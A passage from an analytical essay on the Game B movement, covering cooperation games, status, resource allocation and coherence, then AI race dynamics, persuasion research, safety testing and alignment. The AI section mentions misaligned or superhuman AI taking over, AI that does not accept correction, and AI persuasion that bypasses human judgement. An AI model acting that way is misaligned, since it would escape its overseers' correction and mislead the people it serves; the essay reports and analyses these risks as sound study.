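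Trust is enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a player does better by cheating even if he trusts his partner. Bruns adds that repeated dealings can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, and that in experiments many people begin by cooperating and continue if others do. Fines, rewards and repeated dealings all work with private property in place, so Bruns's way of reaching win-win outcomes doesn't need Schmachtenberger's most radical step.

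### Status, scarcity and prices

Rutt objected that people define themselves by their place in a pecking order. Schmachtenberger replied that nobody can sensibly rank Salvador Dalí against M. C. Escher the way one can rank two bank balances, so each artist could be delighted by the other's work. In Game B, where status comes only from creating things, people would no longer compete for it.

That is true of the paintings, but less so of the painters' reputations, because a visitor who spends an hour with Dalí can't spend that hour with Escher. Newton and Leibniz fought bitterly over who had invented calculus, though neither stood to make much money from it. Schmachtenberger himself gives a good counterexample, in which a basketball player takes a shot when he should have passed because he is in the running for most valuable player, an award for contribution that turns team-mates into rivals.

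Many people also care about rank for its own sake. The economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway reported in 1998 that about half the people they surveyed would accept half the income if it meant earning more than those around them. A society can soften this by having many separate rankings, so that the best baker in town need not envy the best violinist. Game B might well have more rankings than a society that measures success in money, but people would still compete within them.

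Some goods stay scarce however much a society produces. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods. A house with the only view of the bay is an example. Shoppers don't have to compete for carts because a shop can cheaply buy enough for its busiest hour, but no one can supply enough sea views, or enough of the best surgeon's time, for everyone who wants them.

Schmachtenberger's fullest remarks on allocation concern physical resources. He would keep separate accounts for atoms, energy and information because they behave differently. The supply of usable atoms is fixed, so people must recycle them. Energy arrives from the sun at a limited daily rate, and anyone can copy information endlessly. At present the same currency buys all three, which in his view draws investment into software and away from the physical world that software depends on. But making a battery requires all three.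 Engineers who could save copper by using more energy need to know how much energy a kilo of copper is worth, and they can't work that out from separate accounts. Ludwig von Mises raised this problem against socialist planning in 1920, and Schmachtenberger's design needs an answer to it.

Queues and points can replace prices for single goods, and hospitals allocate donated kidneys that way. Feeding America, which supplies many kinds of food to food banks across the United States, used a queue until 2005. It offered donated food to whichever bank had waited longest, and often sent banks things they already had. It then gave each bank an artificial currency, with more for those serving more poor people, and let them bid. Banks soon paid high prices for cereal and almost nothing for fresh vegetables, which they had plenty of. Game B could perhaps use prices like these without large private fortunes,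 but buyers would then bid against one another.

### Who watches whom

Shared property needs a record of who uses it and who damages it. Schmachtenberger wants to recover the openness of a small tribe. He calls this a healthy kind of surveillance, in which people watch over one another because they care, unlike a state that watches everyone from above. His example is the mass shooter whose neighbours later say that he kept to himself. Schmachtenberger argues that in a real community, somebody would have noticed and helped.

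Villages have also watched people who were harming nobody, such as unmarried mothers and religious dissenters, and many of them moved to cities to get away. Watching by neighbours does not keep the state out either. By 1989 the East German secret police had more than 150,000 unofficial informers, many of whom reported on colleagues and friends. Norway has a more limited form of openness. It publishes what everyone earns and pays in tax, and searches fell steeply after 2014, when people became able to see who had looked them up. Rules like that could protect a common fund, but they would not catch the lonely gunman, because neighbours would have to watch his private life to find him.

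Somebody must then act on what people see. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hall said he would meet an offence with curiosity about what had gone wrong, then repair the hurt, and only then correct any imbalance. He compared restraining an offender to holding a two-year-old in a tantrum, firmly and without anger. Rutt warned that new communities often fail at this point, either by becoming dictatorships or by being so tolerant that nobody takes out the rubbish and everyone leaves. Hall's comparison leaves open who would take the parent's role in a community of adults.

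### Coherence, and whether people or institutions come first

Rules cannot cover everything, and the Game B writers rely on coherence for the rest. Rutt defined it for Denizen as a group's ability to work together very effectively through shared knowledge, vocabulary and values, and through trust, emotional openness and good faith. He had reached it fairly often with one other person, but found it harder in a group of three and harder still in a group of four. He thought it hopeless with 25 people on a video call.

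One likely reason is that the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of people. Two people have one relationship to maintain, four have six, 25 have 300, and a village of 150 has 11,175. Large organisations cope by using formal roles, so that most pairs of members never need to understand each other deeply, but Hall wants to escape those roles.

Rutt also worried that coherence sounded like a cult in which everyone believes the same thing. Hall tries to rule this out by counting a group as coherent only if belonging to it makes each member more autonomous, as when a doctor and a farmer can each specialise because they can rely on the other. Rutt called the goal "coherent pluralism" and said the difficulty was deciding where members must agree and where they may differ. Hall described coherence beyond Dunbar's number as the hard problem of Game B, and in 2019 he admitted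 that the group still had not found even a vaguely good approach to it.

Schmachtenberger makes the requirement stricter. He says a group's abilities must grow at least in step with its membership, because otherwise members will do better by leaving or by quietly exploiting it. He cites the physicist Geoffrey West and says that countries and companies all fail this test. But West's own research found that cities are an exception. When a city's population doubles, its total wages, patents and crime all typically more than double. Cities are full of strangers, rivals and private property, so a growing population can make people more productive without coherence in Rutt's sense.

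The original group broke up partly over whether to change people or institutions first, a dispute that was partly about where coherence comes from. Rutt later admitted that he had paid too little attention to people. He told Denizen that institutions consist of people, so more capable people can run better institutions, and better institutions, especially schools, produce more capable people. Hall wants to restore people to the level he considers ordinary for humans before farming, and is wary of trying to engineer superhumans. Schmachtenberger thinks people change mainly because of their surroundings. He told Future Thinkers that almost nobody changes when advised to spend time in nature, but that people do change when they live among others with different habits.

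If each side of a loop improves the other, it isn't clear where to start, but the games in the table suggest an answer. Where people gain by cheating, rules have to come first, because even people who always cooperate would be supporting the cheats. Where people hold back only because they fear that others will cheat, building trust may be enough.

### How Game B is supposed to spread

Peaceful societies have often lost to warlike ones, and Schmachtenberger doesn't want Game B to repeat the fate of Tibet. Since rivals copy any new weapon or invention, he looks for an advantage that others can copy without doing harm, and he believes coherence is the only one. In his thought experiment, a fairly small number of people build a complete society in which nobody gains by lying or hoarding knowledge. It solves problems faster than its neighbours and sells them the solutions, so they depend on it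 and have little reason to attack. It also gives away its methods. Anyone who adopts them has to stop playing win-lose games, so Game B grows when others copy it.

Yet coherence also has a military use. Armies build trust and shared purpose within a unit so that it can defeat other units. Rutt himself quoted the biologist David Sloan Wilson's maxim that selfish individuals beat altruistic ones within a group, while altruistic groups beat selfish groups. Schmachtenberger could answer that an army is only partly coherent, because real coherence includes everyone, even the enemy. That makes his claim true by definition, but an aggressor could still copy the part that helps it fight. The exported solutions are no safer, since an aggressor could use a better battery to power drones.

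Hall argued that Game B could start small and still win, because it would be better at creative collaboration. In his illustration, Game A begins with 1,000,000 units of power and adds 100,000 in each period, while Game B begins with 10,000 and grows by 10 per cent per period. Game B overtakes in the 71st period. But Game A's first increase is also 10 per cent, and if it kept growing at that rate, Game B would always be a hundredth of its size. Hall's result therefore depends on Game A's growth not compounding. This conflicts with the argument that Game A will destroy itself, which depends on its power compounding.

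Rutt thought the main attraction might be company. He suspected many people would swap a BMW and a huge house for a small house among friends. Hall cited work by Joe Edelman, a member of the original group, in which people found potluck picnics more fulfilling than expensive dinners, though people can already hold picnics in Game A. The communities would also have to earn a living. Hall recalled one in Central America that survived by selling things like coconut furniture, and he wanted Game B to sell software and advanced designs. Rutt called this "parasitism" of Game A, which is an odd term because the movement objects to living at others' expense, and fair trade would benefit both sides.

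Rutt mainly objected that he had never seen a reasonable path from Game A to Game B. He said the original group had not even convinced its own members that one existed, and that the present system is very good at keeping people busy inside it. Schmachtenberger replied that the path had to come after a blueprint, which nobody had yet specified adequately, and he offered his account of how Game B would spread only as a thought experiment. In *What's a Meta For?*, Rushkoff more harshly accuses the movement of planning to reboot civilisation and discard everything before it like a spent rocket stage, without any real theory of change. This criticism is unfair to Rutt, whose staged plan begins with villages that still use ordinary hospitals. It fits Schmachtenberger better, since he holds that nobody can retrofit the present system. When Future Thinkers asked him whether anyone was building the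 prototypes, he answered "Kind of but not really", because the existing communities still had to buy their computers from Apple.

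## What technology and AI do in the account

A Game B village would have to buy its computers from an industry that the movement's founders regard as Game A at its most dangerous. The founders worried about artificial intelligence years before ChatGPT appeared. They see the race to build it as a pure form of rivalry, and expect AI to spread deception and speed up every other kind of competition. They also hope, more cautiously, that it might help people think together.

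### The race to build it

In 2019, Hall said on The Jim Rutt Show that AI researchers at companies like Google knew they were in an arms race and that it made them reckless. He said they kept going because they expected somebody else to get ahead if they slowed down. Rutt added that people usually name China as that rival. Schmachtenberger, also speaking on the show, applied the same reasoning to weapons. He argued that once one country builds AI weapons, the others must build them or lose, and that no world authority can forbid it because nobody can use force against a state with nuclear weapons.

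Schmachtenberger's example of a powerful person caught in this trap was Elon Musk. Musk read the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people), helped to found OpenAI in response, and spent years asking for safety rules. By Schmachtenberger's account, Musk then told Joe Rogan that he had more or less given up. Later events fit the argument even better, because OpenAI became a front-runner in the AI race and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Still, the example shows only that a very rich man with no legal power over his competitors could not persuade them to slow down.

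Hall returned to the subject in February 2025, in the Jim Rutt Show episode *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*. Americans were justifying a $500 billion investment in AI on the grounds that China would otherwise win. Hall called this reasoning Moloch, the movement's nickname for multipolar traps, and said it works together with Mammon, the pursuit of money for its own sake. A programmer who won't pay for the best AI tool loses work to one who will, and the subscriptions fund a stronger tool.

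Whether such a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the racers think it is. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 10. If both take the time to test their systems, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. If only one skips the tests, it wins for certain. A winner that skipped the tests causes a disaster with probability p, and the disaster costs each company 100. One company's expected payoffs are then:

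| | The other company tests | The other company skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 5 | −100p |
| It skips the tests | 10 − 100p | 5 − 100p |

A company always does better by skipping the tests if its rival skips them, by 5. If its rival tests, skipping is better only when p is below 5 per cent. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below that level and a stag hunt above it, where neither company wants to cheat a partner it trusts. Companies that greatly fear the technology could therefore keep an agreement, as long as each could check on the other. The 5 per cent threshold also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the two companies, who would want the tests done at a much lower risk.

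### Restraint within states and between them

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising. A session usually had eight to twelve players, many of whom worked on AI or were training to. They formed four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chose its policies and divided up its research effort without knowing the others' choices, and it could keep its own secret.

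Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build the most powerful AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each team in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated. In quite a few sessions, the second-placed team attacked the leader. Cooperation mostly happened when a government nationalised a company or partnered with it.

These results are weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of sessions. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, and they filled in the standard record for only 17 sessions. They also built it so that companies outrun any government that fails to act early, so the game is not evidence that real companies would. The game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish cheating, so players lose the main reason to cooperate in a repeated game. A real race might also reach a point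 after which nobody can punish cheating, though. Rutt and Hall both think it plausible that whoever first builds an AI far beyond human ability could dominate everyone else.

Governments have more power over companies than Schmachtenberger's claim that "economics is deeper than law" implies. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits. In October 2023, the department tightened the rules to cover those too. A state can evidently restrain its own companies during a race, even when they lose sales. But the government imposed these rules to stay ahead of China in that race, and they did not stop any American company from building more powerful AI.

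Controlling a few companies is also easier than controlling everyone who might use what they make. Schmachtenberger argued that once individuals can get catastrophic weapons, law can stop them only through total surveillance. He called this the China strategy and expected it to fail, because a society that controls people so tightly would stop inventing.

Progress between states is much slower. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but they have not agreed on binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The United States has preferred non-binding principles, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks don't stop any country from building the weapons, so Schmachtenberger's case is considerably stronger between states than inside a single country.

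Rutt came to think that this problem stands in the way of Game B. In Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), he argued that countries afraid of attack have to keep growing and inventing, because military power has depended on both since at least 1914. To be free of that pressure, they would need "deep peace", in which nobody even considers war possible, rather than just an absence of war. He suggested abolishing government secrets and having everyone act together against anyone who cheats, but admitted that he had no idea how to achieve this peace. The admission is damaging because Game B was supposed to end this kind of rivalry, but Rutt's argument requires the rivalry between states to end first.

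### Persuasion and the flood of text

Agreements also depend on people being able to tell what is true. Schmachtenberger argued that anyone with useful knowledge gains by hiding it from rivals and gains more by misleading them. He saw this at every level, from intelligence agencies fighting over a budget to colleagues competing for the same promotion. He thought technology that can tailor a falsehood to each individual would make coordination impossible. Hall spoke of a "war on sense-making", in which companies and campaigns use AI and brain science to influence people in ways that bypass their judgement.

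Later research supports the worry about AI persuasion more than the worry about arguments tailored to individuals. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. Special training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while fitting the argument to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,000 people each discussed with a model a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model replied with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

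Rutt worried more about quantity. He expected a "flood of sludge" from language models and compared it to the email spam of the mid-1990s, which better filters eventually beat. In 2023 he predicted that within about two years people would go online through their own AI agents, which would remove the junk and advertisements, though he feared they would also put one more layer between people and reality. Many people do now get their information through AI summaries, but mostly from the large companies he hoped to bypass.

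### Speeding up everything else

Schmachtenberger worries even about AI that is not superhuman. organism.earth describes *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), his conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens, as being about AI accelerating the "metacrisis", meaning all the global dangers taken together. Rutt, who credited the idea to Schmachtenberger, told Clearer Thinking that ordinary AI makes marketing, factories and supply chains more efficient, so Game A reaches its limits sooner and Game B has less time to grow.

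Rutt agreed that this was a real risk but thought Schmachtenberger underestimated how much AI would help outsiders. Personal computers had ruined nearly all the older computer companies, he said, and the internet had ruined newspapers. He urged people building alternatives to master AI quickly, preferably with open models that no large company controls. His history is right, but it doesn't help the case for Game B much, because the outsiders who won included Apple and Google, which became two of the largest companies in Game A.

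Hall thinks AI is a different kind of danger from most others. A long-lasting industrial chemical is only an output of the economy, whereas AI is also an input, because people use each version to build the next. He gave the example of a programming job that AI cuts from 3,000 hours to 1,000. How much this speeds up AI development depends on what else takes time. If programming is 40 per cent of the work, doing it three times as fast shortens the whole project by about 27 per cent, and even instant programming would shorten it by only 40 per cent. The maximum saving grows as AI takes over the design of experiments and the rest of the research.

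Schmachtenberger nevertheless told The Jim Rutt Show that preventing an AGI disaster, like preventing any other single danger, would not gain much time. That holds if the dangers are of similar size. If five independent dangers each have a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation in any year, the chance that civilisation has ended reaches 50 per cent after about 14 years. Removing one danger extends that to about 17 years. But if AI's yearly risk is 6 per cent and the other four stay at 1 per cent, removing AI extends the time from about 7 years to about 17. Anyone who thinks AI is by far the largest danger therefore has good reason to work on it first.

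### Is checking a technology "NP-hard"?

Schmachtenberger says safety checks can't keep up with faster invention, because inventing a technology takes "polynomial" work while checking it for side effects is "NP-hard".

Both terms come from the theory of computation. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n². For an input of size 50, n² is 2,500. Trying every combination of 50 yes-or-no choices takes 2⁵⁰ steps, more than a quadrillion. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

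To prove that a problem is NP-hard, a mathematician precisely defines its inputs and what counts as an answer, then gives a reduction, a polynomial-time procedure that turns any case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. Schmachtenberger gives no reduction, and he does not say whether the input is a blueprint or the whole planet, or how to recognise a side effect. The comparison is also reversed, because solutions to NP problems are easy to check but may be hard to find.

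The claim has some truth as an analogy. Testing 30 chemicals takes 30 tests individually and 435 in pairs, but they can form more than a billion mixtures. Regulators test the most likely combinations, then monitor the results and withdraw what does harm. NP-hardness wouldn't rule out this approach, because it concerns the worst cases. Chip designers routinely solve large NP-hard problems when they check circuits, because the cases they meet are often easier.

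Withdrawing a technology comes too late if its harm is permanent. The Great Simplification (2024), in an episode with Schmachtenberger, gives the example of leaded petrol, which the law restricted only after it had damaged many people's minds. The argument is that developers of powerful technologies with uncertain and irreversible effects should have to prove that they are safe first. Rutt pointed out in 2019 that if nobody can foresee a technology's effects, this advice amounts to never doing anything. Restricting the rule to irreversible harm makes it more practical, but some authority still has to enforce it, and developers in rival countries have to obey it too.

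### Tools for thinking together

When Denizen asked whether technology could help groups to think better, Hall first answered that they should use it with extreme care, since recklessness with technology is typical of Game A. He was especially wary of brain implants like those from Musk's company Neuralink, which might one day let people share thoughts directly. He didn't rule them out, but he feared that a small design flaw could cause enormous trouble. He would rather restore older human abilities, which evolution has already tested.

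Rutt said that designers should settle the protocols before they build any tools. The internet's basic protocol beat several rival standards, and a huge network grew on top of it. Similarly, villages of about 150 people would need rules for what may cross their boundaries before anybody wrote "a better Facebook". But the internet's protocols also carry the spam and disinformation that Rutt complained about, since a protocol can deliver messages reliably whether or not they are true.

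By 2025 Hall had in mind an "intimate AI" that would run on hardware in its owner's home, learn from the owner's life, screen incoming messages and act as a kind of wisdom coach. He told The Jim Rutt Show that AI can be aligned only with something that has a soul, and that a person has one but humanity as a whole does not. He also wanted the commons or the church, rather than the state or the market, to guide AI. He uses "church" to mean any community that shared practices and values bind into a whole. Rutt, who treats a community's principles as hypotheses to test, preferred a network of agents linked to people he trusted. Hall replied that the network has to start with individuals who are clear about their own values.

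Eight billion people who disagree have no single set of wishes for an AI to follow, and one can accept this without believing in souls. But giving each person a loyal AI would not resolve their disagreements, and would help each of them compete against the others. Hall expects ethical people to cooperate, so his plan can help produce the kind of people Game B needs only if such people already exist. The plan would also give many more people access to powerful technology, which is what alarmed him about gene editing in 2019.

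### Rivalry or alignment

Hall's plan depends on engineers being able to make an AI loyal. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks they don't know how. He told Rutt in *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* that programmers write the program that trains an AI, but the training adjusts a huge set of numbers that nobody fully understands. If the AI misbehaves, no one can find the faulty line and correct it. Soares compares a superhuman AI to a genie that hears the wish perfectly well and does something else. Someone has to learn how to give an AI a chosen goal, and how to make it accept correction, before anyone argues over who should command it.

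Rutt objected that researchers can increasingly see what goes on inside AI systems. Soares answered that the systems are growing faster than researchers' understanding of them. If he is right, ending rivalry would not be enough, because a patient Game B civilisation with no competitors could still build a machine that did not act as its makers intended.

The best reply from the Game B side is that solving alignment would not be enough either. An AI that obeys its owner can still run a propaganda campaign or empty a fishery, and a company in a race may not use a safe method if a faster one exists. Landry adds a danger that doesn't require AI to be superhuman or disobedient. Rutt told Clearer Thinking that, in Landry's view, people will hand over more and more decisions to cheap, competent machines until they can no longer make those decisions themselves. Landry also expects computing to crowd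 out living habitats over a century or more, though Rutt was less convinced.

The two camps are closer in practice than their diagnoses suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed in September 2025, forecasts that a race between the United States and China will help misaligned AI take over. Soares, a specialist in alignment, wants an international treaty to ban the race to superintelligence. Although Rutt co-founded the Game B movement for better coordination and took the danger seriously, he tentatively thought the treaty a mistake. In 2023 he had dismissed an open letter calling for a six-month pause as futile.

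The example of the two companies shows why neither alignment research nor enforcement is safe alone. Suppose skipping the tests carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the tests remove all the risk. Two companies that trust each other will both test. Now suppose alignment research cuts the danger of skipping to 4 per cent. Each company then gains by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip and the risk rises from zero to 4 per cent. Partial technical progress can therefore make the world less safe unless somebody enforces the tests. Enforcement protects people only if researchers know what to test for.
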